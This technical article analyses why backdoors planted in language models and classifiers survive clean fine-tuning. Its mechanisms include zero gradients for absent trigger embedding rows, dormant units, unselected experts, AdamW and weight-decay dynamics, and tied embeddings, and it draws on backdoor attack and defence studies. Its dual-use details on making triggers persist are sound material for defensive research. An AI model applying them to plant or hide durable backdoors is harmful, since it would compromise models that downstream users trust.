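# Why clean fine-tuning leaves some backdoors in place: triggers stored in parameters that clean data rarely updates

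## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and parameters that receive no gradient

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a pattern of pixels, or a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text). The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who hid a trojan in a neural network in 2013. Attacks on text models followed around 2020, and researchers have studied attacks on large language models extensively since 2024.

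The planted behaviour is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware, which is code that runs when someone loads the model file and for which scanners exist. A poisoned model needs no malicious code because it has learned a conditional rule.

A simple example of a backdoor is the sentiment classifier for film reviews that Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. It labels a review positive whenever the review contains a meaningless string such as "cf". The classifier gave one scathing sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted.

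Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that it labels correctly. The attack success rate, which Kurita and colleagues call the label flip rate, is the share of truly negative reviews that it labels positive after the experimenter inserts the trigger. Truly positive reviews are excluded because the model would label most of them positive anyway. Even an unpoisoned classifier had an attack success rate of 4.2%, because it misread some negative reviews. A working backdoor pushes this rate towards 100% and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) points out that an attack that wrecks clean accuracy is of little use because the owner would notice.

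### Two settings

Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains no trigger. People use it to teach a model a new task or to try to remove a suspected backdoor.

In the more common setting, a victim downloads a model and fine-tunes it. The attacker has already planted the backdoor in the published weights (weight poisoning) and has no control over the fine-tuning. Building on other people's weights is widespread. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and finds large family trees of models fine-tuned from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads there go to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, and 7% go to models that have been modified two or more times. A backdoor in a popular parent model could therefore go through several rounds of clean fine-tuning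 before anyone uses the backdoor.

Persistence is the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning, compared with the rate before it, and it varies widely between backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by simply training on poisoned examples. Fine-tuning on clean film-review data then reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, representative attacks in their experiments lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. Clean fine-tuning barely affects other backdoors. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies AI agents that search for information, between 5 and 30 epochs (passes through the data) of clean fine-tuning did not consistently restore the quality of answers to triggered inputs, even after 30% of the model was pruned.

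The other setting is federated learning, in which a server sends a shared model to many clients, each client trains its copy on private data, and the server averages their updates into a new shared model. An attacker who controls one client can submit updates that carry a backdoor. The honest clients' data contain no trigger, so their later updates act on the backdoor as clean fine-tuning would. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), an attacker who merely trains on backdoored inputs fails because averaging cancels most of the contribution and the joint model quickly loses the rest. The paper also describes a stronger attack, model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the update enough to survive the averaging.

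### What a gradient step changes

At each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimiser moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of the method, a larger gradient produces a larger move. A parameter whose gradient is zero does not change unless the optimiser also applies a rule that does not depend on the gradient, such as shrinking all weights slightly at each step. The clean gradient is the gradient computed on trigger-free data.

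A model uses some parameters on every input and others on only a few. A language model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding row, in a table. One of the models in Khilar's experiments has 49,152 such rows, and a twenty-word sentence uses perhaps two dozen of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. Each layer contains units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number, called its activation. A dormant unit's activation is zero or close to it on clean inputs. Some large models also have layers that contain parallel sub-networks called experts. A component called the router selects a few experts to process each token, and the rest are not used for that token.

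Whole layers are usually active on every input. But if the person fine-tuning the model freezes the early layers, the optimiser doesn't update them, whatever the data contain.

Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings as triggers partly because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, and partly because fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to such a word. They reasoned that the embedding rows of rare words are "likely to have close to zero gradient". This is a plausible assumption behind the attack's design, but they did not measure it in the paper.

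### Where the name "gradient starvation" comes from

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, before it was applied to backdoors. They used it to describe a competition between features, where a feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. They analysed a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes. Every example of one class contains a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains $x_2$. The other class contains neither, so the presence of either one is enough to determine the label.

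Each update in this network is proportional to the label minus the predicted probability. The network learns $x_1$ faster, because it is everywhere. Once $x_1$ has pushed the predicted probability close to one, the difference is close to zero, also on the examples that contain $x_2$, and the weights that would detect $x_2$ all but stop growing. Suppose training ends when every example of the class reaches a confidence of $1-\delta$. The confidence on an input that contains only $x_2$ is then at most

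$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}.$$

For a feature that identifies the class perfectly, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the bound is 72%. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that each hidden unit responds to only one class from the start. In the accompanying experiment, which requires fewer assumptions, the researchers brightened all the dog pictures in a cats-and-dogs dataset, darkened all the cat pictures, and trained an ordinary deep network on the result. The network scored 100% on altered test images and 43.2% on untouched ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

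Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the observation into a definition. Write $s_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening the one weakens what the network ends up learning about the other. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters. Their illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows, and from then on it has no errors left that would teach it chess. Their remedy supports this reading. They added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the strong feature from driving the loss to nothing, and on a task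 of classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities the accuracy on the worst-served group rose from about 40% to 83%.

Backdoor research still uses the term in this older sense, sometimes for an effect that helps the defender. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that attaches a shallow branch to the network during training on poisoned data. The shallow branch fits the trigger first, so the deep branch initially receives almost no gradient for learning the backdoor. Without further intervention, the deep branch eventually memorises the backdoor. Outside backdoor research, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term to common words that crowd out rare ones in language-model training, and *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies it to a loss of learning signal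 in reinforcement learning.

When applied to backdoor persistence, "starved" describes a parameter instead of a feature. A parameter is starved when it receives little or no gradient from clean data, even if nothing competes with it.

### Unused parameters and fitted data

A clean gradient can be small for two different reasons, and much of the argument about persistence depends on distinguishing them. A parameter's gradient is roughly the product of the error at the model's output and the parameter's influence on that output, so the gradient is zero if either factor is zero.

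The influence is zero when clean inputs do not use the parameter. The row for "cf" is an example if no clean review contains "cf". Tachet des Combes and colleagues' analysis includes another example, a unit whose activation is zero on all the training data from the start, so its incoming weights never receive an update. Training for longer or on a harder task does not update such parameters unless some clean input uses them.

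The error is zero or nearly zero when the model already fits the clean data. If a classifier gives a positive review a 0.5 probability of being positive, the error signal is 0.5. At a probability of 0.999, the error signal is 0.001, and every gradient from that review is about 500 times smaller. This shrinks the gradients across the whole network, whether or not the parameters hold a backdoor, until the data include examples that the model gets wrong.

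The choice of fine-tuning data affects what an experiment can show. If a backdoor survives fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task that substantially changes the rest of the network, its survival cannot be explained by the model having already fitted the data. If it survives fine-tuning on examples the model already labels correctly, hardly any parameters may have changed, so its survival is weak evidence that it was stored in parameters that clean data rarely updates. The same ambiguity arises in federated learning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that model replacement works better when the shared model is close to convergence. At that stage the honest clients' errors, and therefore their updates, are presumably small, whichever parameters the attacker has altered.

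Real cases also fall between "used" and "unused". A rare string may appear a few times in a large clean dataset, and a nearly dormant unit still activates occasionally. Many triggers are not rare strings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates and topics among current forms of trigger, and clean text may well use the parameters that process those. A backdoor also doesn't need an altered embedding row. Khilar froze the whole embedding table while planting backdoors, and they still worked on nearly every triggered prompt, so other parts of the network must have stored them.

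### Two questions and the evidence for them

A serious rival to the missing-gradient explanation is that the clean gradient reaches the relevant parameters but does not push against the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues note that, to a first approximation, a small step of fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only if the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor task point in opposing directions. Cui and colleagues used this idea in an attack that searches for trigger tokens that align the two gradients. The cosine similarity between the gradients (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.20 to 0.60, and the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 100%, whereas the rate for the unoptimised trigger had dropped to 70%. This is a single comparison on one task, and the attacks differ in their triggers as well as in gradient similarity. It also does not rule out missing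 gradient, since a search over the vocabulary might settle on tokens that clean text seldom contains.

The other, practical question is whether defenders can find and repair the parameters that clean training leaves unchanged. These parameters may keep a backdoor, but the lack of updates may also make them easier to identify.

A derivation can prove that a given parameter receives exactly zero gradient from a given batch, but not whether the backdoor depends on that parameter alone. To test that, researchers plant backdoors in chosen places and then fine-tune the model, though choosing the location makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Results from older models may also not hold for newer ones. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones.

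Measuring how far each weight moved takes little compute, but it doesn't show which weights the backdoor depends on. Khilar compared fine-tuned models with their originals and could usually name a token of the trigger from the changes in the early layers. Yet after he restored all of those weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the changes helped identify the trigger but weren't necessary for the backdoor to work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for internal activity. In language models that switch from English to French or German at a trigger, the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch. Repair experiments such as Khilar's are the stronger test because they change the suspected parameters and check whether the behaviour goes away.

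Scans of released models come closest to a defender's actual position, but a scanner must also avoid flagging clean models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models. It classed four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classed all 17 clean models as suspicious. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate for its own scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. That scanner reconstructs likely triggers by running the model, and works best where the trigger produces one fixed response. A defender can use it to learn that a model probably has a backdoor and roughly what triggers it, but not which parameters to repair.

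## What one clean batch does to each kind of parameter

Let $L$ be the average loss on a batch of clean examples. Training software computes each parameter's clean gradient with the chain rule, working backwards through the layers from the error at the model's output. At each intermediate vector, it computes how fast $L$ would change if that vector changed. This rate is called the backpropagated signal, $\delta$. A weight's gradient is a sum over all the places in the batch where the model uses the weight. Each term is the signal at that place multiplied by the value the weight acts on. If the model doesn't use the weight anywhere in the batch, the gradient is zero.

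### Embedding rows

Suppose that position $s$ in the batch holds the token $t_s$. The model copies row $E_{t_s}$ of its embedding table into the input vector $x_s$ for that position. A change to the row for token $v$ therefore affects the positions that hold $v$ directly, and it affects the loss only through them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_v}=\sum_{s:\,t_s=v}\delta_s,\qquad \delta_s=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_s}.$$

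If $v$ does not occur in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero, however badly the model does on the batch. This holds for models that use the table only to read their input. The result is considerably different for the many language models that also use the table to produce their output.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that a language model had hardly seen in training. They reasoned that if the input and output tables are separate, only weight decay can change the input row of a token that is absent from the batch, so the rows of unseen tokens should keep their small starting values or shrink towards zero. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the length of a row correlated strongly with how often the token had occurred. Across the models they tested, confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the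 vocabulary. A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so it will usually leave far more rows than that without a gradient.

Each embedding row corresponds to a token, which may be only part of a word. If the tokeniser splits a made-up trigger word into fragments that also occur in ordinary words, clean text containing those fragments produces nonzero gradients for their rows.

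When a rare token occurs in a batch, its row gets an ordinary gradient, but the total over the whole run is small because few batches contain the token. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in a training corpus with a common one, using batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At the frequencies it uses, the rare token appears in about one batch in 7,300 and the common one in practically every batch. *TIDE* concludes that the rare token's row accumulates at most $10^{-5}$ times as much squared gradient as the common token's. However, these frequencies, combined with the paper's tenfold allowance for differences in gradient size, seem to support a ratio nearer $10^{-3}$. With either ratio, Kurita and colleagues' expectation of a gradient "close to zero" is reasonable for the average over many batches, but not for a batch that contains the trigger token.

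### Units that are off on clean inputs

A unit takes an input vector $x$, computes $a=w\cdot x+b$, passes $a$ through an activation function $\phi$, and adds $\phi(a)\,u$ to what the next layer receives. Here $w$ holds the incoming weights, $b$ is the bias and $u$ holds the outgoing weights. With $\delta$ as the signal at the next layer's input, and the sums running over every position in the batch,

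$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum \phi'(a)\,(u\cdot\delta)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\sum \phi(a)\,\delta.$$

The most common activation function in image networks is the ReLU, $\phi(a)=\max(0,a)$. When $a$ is negative, the function's output and slope are both zero. If $a$ is negative on every clean input, the outgoing weights get no gradient because they multiply zero. The incoming weights and the bias get none because a small change to them leaves the output at zero. A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so this holds only if $a$ is negative at every location in every clean image.

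This zero gradient is less reliable than the one for an absent token's row, because the vector $x$ comes from earlier layers, which fine-tuning changes. If the change pushes $a$ above zero on some clean input, the unit starts to receive gradient. Defenders also tend to rank units by average activation, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), and a unit with a very low average may still be active on a few inputs.

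Most language models use smoother functions. GELU is $a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SiLU is $a\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both approach zero for very negative $a$ but never switch off completely:

| Value of $a$ | ReLU output, slope | GELU output, slope | SiLU output, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0, 0 | −0.0040, −0.012 | −0.14, −0.088 |
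| −6 | 0, 0 | −5.9 × 10⁻⁹, −3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.015, −0.012 |

At $a=-6$, a GELU unit is off for most purposes, but a SiLU unit still passes back about 1% of the gradient. Each function has zero slope at one point, about −0.75 for GELU and −1.28 for SiLU, but its output there is not zero, so the outgoing weights still get a gradient. The output and the slope are never both zero at any finite $a$. The claim that a dormant unit gets no gradient from clean data is therefore exact for ReLU units that no clean input switches on, a good approximation for strongly negative GELU units, and doubtful for SiLU units.

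### Experts that the router does not select

A layer with experts, called a mixture-of-experts layer, adds up the outputs of the set $S(x)$ that the router selects for a token:

$$y=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,f_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. Let $\theta_i$ be the expert's parameters and $J_i$ the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to them. The gradient is

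$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}=\sum_{x:\,i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,J_i(x)^{\top}\delta.$$

If the router never selects expert $i$ on the clean batch, every weight in that expert gets a gradient of exactly zero, whatever activation function the expert uses. The formula has the same form as the one for embedding rows, and an embedding table can be seen as a layer that routes each token to its own vector.

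The router itself keeps learning, because the weights $g_i$ of the selected experts affect the loss. What happens to the score of an unselected expert depends on the design. Some routers turn the scores of all experts into weights with a softmax (a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one) and then keep only the largest few. In that case the score $r_j$ of an unselected expert $j$ has the gradient

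$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j}=-g_j\,(\delta\cdot y).$$

The unselected expert's score $r_j$ rises when the layer's current output increases the loss, because a higher $r_j$ reduces the weight on the selected experts. Other routers apply the softmax only to the selected scores, so the task loss gives $r_j$ no gradient. Many training recipes also add a balancing loss, which penalises uneven use and pushes tokens towards underused experts.

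An expert can therefore go from zero gradient to a normal one partway through fine-tuning, even if the data stays the same. This happens once a change in the router, or in the layers before it, routes a single clean token to that expert.

### Early layers, frozen layers and adapters

Every clean input passes through the early layers. For a weight matrix $W$ in the first of $m$ layers, which multiplies the vector $x$, the gradient is

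$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum \delta_1\,x^{\top},\qquad \delta_1=J_2^{\top}J_3^{\top}\cdots J_m^{\top}\,\delta_m,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_m$ are the signals at the outputs of the first and last layers, and $J_k$ now holds the derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input. The sum is zero only if the errors vanish or happen to cancel. A long product of matrices can shrink the signal, and in old, deep networks it often did. Modern architectures add each layer's input to its output, so each $J_k$ is the identity matrix plus a correction and the signal has a direct route back. Early layers may well learn less than late ones, but they are not starved in the way that an absent token's row is.

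Freezing a weight stops it from changing. The loss still depends on the weight, and its gradient would generally not be zero, but either the software does not compute the gradient or the optimiser does not apply it. We therefore cannot tell from a frozen layer whether clean data would have overwritten its weights.

Adapter training freezes many more parameters. In low-rank adaptation, the most common form, each chosen matrix $W$ stays fixed and the training program learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, which change the layer's output from $Wx$ to $(W+BA)x$. If the adapters sit only in the attention and feed-forward layers, the whole embedding table is frozen too. The rows for "the" and "cf" then both stay unchanged, however often each token appears in the clean data.

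### A small gradient and a small movement

In plain gradient descent, a parameter moves by the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient, so a small gradient means a small step. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, for which this is not true. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the widely used training library, gives the rule. For each coordinate the optimiser keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

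$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages are still biased toward their starting value of zero. The defaults are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and weight decay $\lambda=0.01$. When a parameter's current gradient is zero, only the decay factor in front of $\theta_{t-1}$ and any momentum left in $m$ can move it.

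Whether the rule applies depends on a software detail. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimiser takes a step when a parameter's gradient is 0 but skips the parameter when its gradient is "None", meaning no gradient reached it. A frozen layer's gradient is normally "None", so the layer doesn't even decay. An embedding table is stored as a single block, so if the batch uses any of its tokens, the whole table gets a gradient, with zeros in the unused rows, and the optimiser updates every row. The same goes for a dormant unit that shares a weight matrix with active ones. An idle expert's gradient may be 0 or "None", depending on whether the programmer stacked the experts in one block or stored them separately.

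Weight decay alone changes very little at fine-tuning learning rates. Take $\eta=2\times10^{-5}$, $\lambda=0.01$ and about 6,300 steps, which is three passes in batches of 32 through some 67,000 examples. An unused row ends up multiplied by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{6300}=(1-2\times10^{-7})^{6300}\approx 0.9987.$$

An unused row shrinks by about 0.13% and keeps its direction. Kurita and colleagues also trained for three epochs with this learning rate and batch size, but they lowered the learning rate linearly over the run, which would roughly halve the shrinkage. With PyTorch's default learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the same number of steps would remove about 6%, and 500,000 steps would remove over 99%. Pretraining can therefore shrink an unused row to almost nothing, but ordinary fine-tuning cannot.

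The calculation assumes AdamW, in which weight decay "does not accumulate in the momentum nor variance", according to the documentation. The older form of Adam with weight decay adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient before the division. This gives an unused row a small but steady gradient pointing away from zero, and Adam's division removes most of the effect of its small size. Each coordinate can then move towards zero by about $\eta$ per step, or up to 0.126 over 6,300 steps at a constant learning rate, which is enough to bring a coordinate of 0.05 close to zero. This result is derived, not measured, but it means that AdamW and the older form could have very different effects on an embedding-row backdoor.

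If a token occurred in an earlier batch, momentum can still move its weights when their current gradient is zero. The PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* gives an example with a single weight and a learning rate of 1. After a step with a large gradient, the programmer sets the gradient to exactly zero and runs the optimiser again, and the weight still moves by 0.576.

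For a rare trigger token the interesting case is a single, late occurrence. Suppose the token appears in one clean batch well into the run and never again. The row has had no gradient until then, so $m$ and $v$ both start at zero, and the corrections for the first steps have worn off. Let $g$ be one coordinate of the row's gradient in that batch. After $k$ further steps,

$$m=(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{k}\,g,\qquad v=(1-\beta_2)\beta_2^{k}\,g^2.$$

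The size of $g$ cancels when the optimiser divides $m$ by $\sqrt v$. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the total movement is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k}\approx\eta\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.0316}\cdot\frac{1}{1-0.9005}\approx 32\,\eta.$$

The first step accounts for about 3.2 learning rates, and momentum adds the rest over the next few dozen steps. An occurrence in the first batch of the run would produce only about 6 learning rates of movement in total, because the early correction makes the steps smaller.

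At $\eta=2\times10^{-5}$, the late occurrence moves every coordinate by about 0.00064, whether its gradient was 0.1 or 0.001. Plain gradient descent would move a coordinate with a gradient of 0.001 by $2\times10^{-8}$, about 30,000 times less. The movement is independent of gradient size as long as $|g|$ is well above $3\times10^{-7}$. Below that, $\sqrt v$ is no longer large compared with $\epsilon$, and the movement shrinks.

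The same sum limits how far the row for any rare token can move. Each further occurrence adds to $v$, which can only shrink the steps caused by the other occurrences. Ignoring decay, a row whose token appears in $n$ clean batches moves by at most about $32\,n\,\eta$ per coordinate, or 0.0064 for ten batches. A parameter with a steady gradient in every batch could move by about $\eta$ each time, or 0.126 over the run. Under Adam, rare rows move less than rows in constant use because their tokens occur less often, not because each occurrence has a weak effect.

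Some optimisers leave absent rows unchanged. PyTorch's *SparseAdam* updates the parameters and their running averages only where the gradient has entries, so an absent row neither decays nor drifts on old momentum, whereas ordinary Adam updates every row. *SparseAdam* requires an embedding table that produces gradients in a sparse format.

Rounding can also keep a weight from changing. Near 0.05, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent values only in steps of about 0.00024. Unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, an update of 0.00002 leaves such a weight unchanged, even when its gradient is large.

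### Tables that serve as both input and output

A language model computes a final vector $h$, called the hidden state, and uses it to score every token in its vocabulary. Token $v$ gets the score, or logit, $z_v=e_v\cdot h$, where $e_v$ is the token's row in an output table. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_v$. In a model with tied embeddings, the input and output tables are the same. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie them, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that do not. Tying is more common in small and medium-sized models.

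For one predicted position with the correct token $y$, the loss is $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y$. Its derivative with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v-1$ if $v$ is the correct token and $p_v$ if it is not. Averaging over the $N$ predictions in the batch and adding the input part gives the gradient of a tied row:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}=\sum_{s:\,t_s=v}\delta_s+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(p_v(h_n)-\mathbf 1[y_n=v]\bigr)\,h_n.$$

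Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues (2026), in *AF-Muon*, describe the two parts as a sparse lookup gradient and a dense output gradient. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the output part again, into "label hits", where $v$ is the correct answer, and a "softmax background" that comes from every other prediction. A token that is absent from the clean data has no lookups or label hits, but it still receives the background gradient, which is the average of $p_v(h_n)\,h_n$, the token's probability times the hidden state. Clean training therefore updates a trigger's row even if the trigger never appears in clean text, and it lowers the probability that the model outputs the trigger.

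Experiments suggest that the output part matters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than those models' input tables. They traced this to output gradients, which dominate early in training, and scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias. However, they studied the training of a model as a whole, not fine-tuning or the rows of absent tokens in particular.

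The background also disappears when someone fine-tunes a language model as a classifier. The classifier has an output layer for its few labels instead of a softmax over the vocabulary, so an absent token's embedding row again gets a gradient of exactly zero, even if the model had tied embeddings in pretraining. Kurita and colleagues' sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers worked this way.

How far can the background move an absent row? Suppose the model gives the token a probability of $10^{-6}$ at every position and one coordinate of the average hidden state is 1. The gradient is $10^{-6}$. Over 6,300 steps at $\eta=2\times10^{-5}$, plain gradient descent would move the coordinate by about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. Adam divides the gradient by its own typical size, so if the sign stays the same each step is close to $\eta$, and the ceiling is

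$$6300\times 2\times10^{-5}=0.126.$$

This is about a million times as far, and more than the full magnitude of a coordinate whose value is 0.05. A linearly falling learning rate halves the maximum distance. A coordinate whose gradient keeps changing sign will move much less than the maximum, because its steps largely cancel.

The constant $\epsilon$ lowers the ceiling further. For a steady gradient $g$, each step is $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$, which is 99% of the learning rate at $|g|=10^{-6}$, half at $10^{-8}$, and 1% at $10^{-10}$. The gradient also shrinks as the row moves, because the movement reduces the token probability that produces it. Suppose a row has 2,048 coordinates and the average hidden state has magnitude 1 in each. Moving every coordinate by 0.0045 against the sign of the hidden state lowers the token's logit by about 9.2, which divides its probability by about 10,000.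 A token that started at $10^{-6}$ is then at $10^{-10}$, and $\epsilon$ has nearly stopped the row's movement. Even if the row kept moving at 1% of the learning rate for the rest of the run, each coordinate would move only about 0.0013 further.

Under these assumptions, the row moves by roughly 0.006 per coordinate rather than 0.126. If the average hidden state were a tenth as large, the row could move about ten times as far. These derived figures suggest that an absent trigger's row changes by perhaps a tenth of its size or more under Adam in a tied model, compared with 0.13% in an untied one. How much such a change would weaken a backdoor also depends on its direction and on the layers that use the row.

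The closest measurements come from *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026). Kar trained a very small language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 entries, half of which never occurred. After training, the average log-probability of the unused entries was −13.5 with gradient descent and −21.7 with Adam at the default $\beta_2$, or about $10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-10}$, so Adam made them several thousand times less probable. The probability under Adam is below $\epsilon$, as one would expect if $\epsilon$ slows the process, and Kar notes that a positive $\epsilon$ suppresses the effect. The model's output table was untied and the learning rate was 150 times the one used above, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not the estimated distance.

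Kar also proves that, in a model with only output biases, an optimiser that uses just the sign of the gradient lowers the logit of a token that never occurs by exactly $\eta$ at every step, however improbable the token already is. Adam comes close to this when gradients are steady and $\epsilon$ is negligible.

A related distortion affects tokens that occur occasionally. When such a token is the correct answer, its logit gets one large upward push, and between occurrences it gets many small downward ones. Gradient descent adds these up, and they balance when the predicted probability matches the token's frequency. Adam's $v$ is largest just after an occurrence, so Adam shrinks the upward push and enlarges the later downward ones. In Kar's small model with $\beta_2=0.95$, tokens expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch ended up with about a fifteenth (geometric mean) of the probability they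 should have had. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the bias was too small to distinguish from incomplete training. Fine-tuning is more prone to this bias than pretraining because smaller batches make it worse. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) had earlier proposed a gate that scales down part of the gradient on rare tokens' rows.

The direction of the drift is predictable. Each absent token's gradient is a weighted average of the same hidden states, so all absent tokens get nearly the same gradient, up to a scale factor. Land and Bartolo use this to find under-trained tokens in tied models, where the length of a row is no longer a reliable sign of under-training. They average the rows of some tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way. Kar shows that a common shift in the output table does not change an untied model's predictions, but in a tied model it also shifts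 the input vectors, including the trigger's.

Newer optimisers may remove the protection that $\epsilon$ gives. Muon, which developers have used to train very large models, normally updates only the hidden weight matrices and leaves the embeddings to AdamW, so the calculations above still apply. Lagzian and colleagues' AF-Muon replaces AdamW for the tied embedding table too. It rescales each row's accumulated gradient to a fixed length if enough of the row's coordinates are non-zero, which they report is typical with a full softmax. The row for a token that never occurs then moves as far in each step as the row for a common word, however small its gradient. They tested AF-Muon in training from scratch, where it gave lower validation loss than the AdamW hybrid, but did not test backdoors or fine-tuning.

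## Why an unchanged parameter can still lose its backdoor

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without changing the parameters that store it, because those parameters affect the output only through the rest of the network, which fine-tuning does change.

A toy model with two weights is enough to show this. Let $c$ be the vector for a sentence and $w$ a pair of weights that the model uses on every input. The score is $w\cdot c$, and a positive score means a positive review. A trigger adds its own vector $e$, so the triggered score is $w\cdot(c+e)$. Take $w=(1,1)$, $c=(2,0)$ and $e=(0,-4)$. The clean score is 2 and the triggered score is −2, so the trigger flips the label. Clean data never contain the trigger, so $e$ stays the same whatever happens to $w$:

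| $w$ | Clean score | Triggered score | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before fine-tuning | 2 | −2 | works |
| (1.2, 1) | 2.4 | −1.6 | survives, weaker |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 2.4 | −2 | survives, same strength |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 2.4 | −2.4 | survives, stronger |
| (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 | +0.8 | gone |

All four outcomes give the same clean score, so testing this sentence can't tell them apart. They differ only in the second weight, which doesn't affect the score of $c$ because the second coordinate of $c$ is zero.

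Other clean sentences do use the second weight. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a positive review with the vector $(1,-3)$. The original model wrongly gives it a score of −2, and a gradient step that corrects the error moves $w$ in proportion to $(1,-3)$. A step of $0.2\times(1,-3)$ changes $w$ to $(1.2, 0.4)$, which removes the backdoor. If all the fine-tuning sentences had looked like $c$, only the first weight would have changed and the backdoor would have survived. In both cases, $e$ receives no gradient.

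### The effect of one clean step

Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs, and let $L_c$ be the loss on clean data. Call their gradients $g_b$ and $g_c$. Kurita and colleagues expand the change in the backdoor loss over the first step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$:

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)-L_b(\theta)=-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_c+O(\eta^2).$$

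If the inner product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor.

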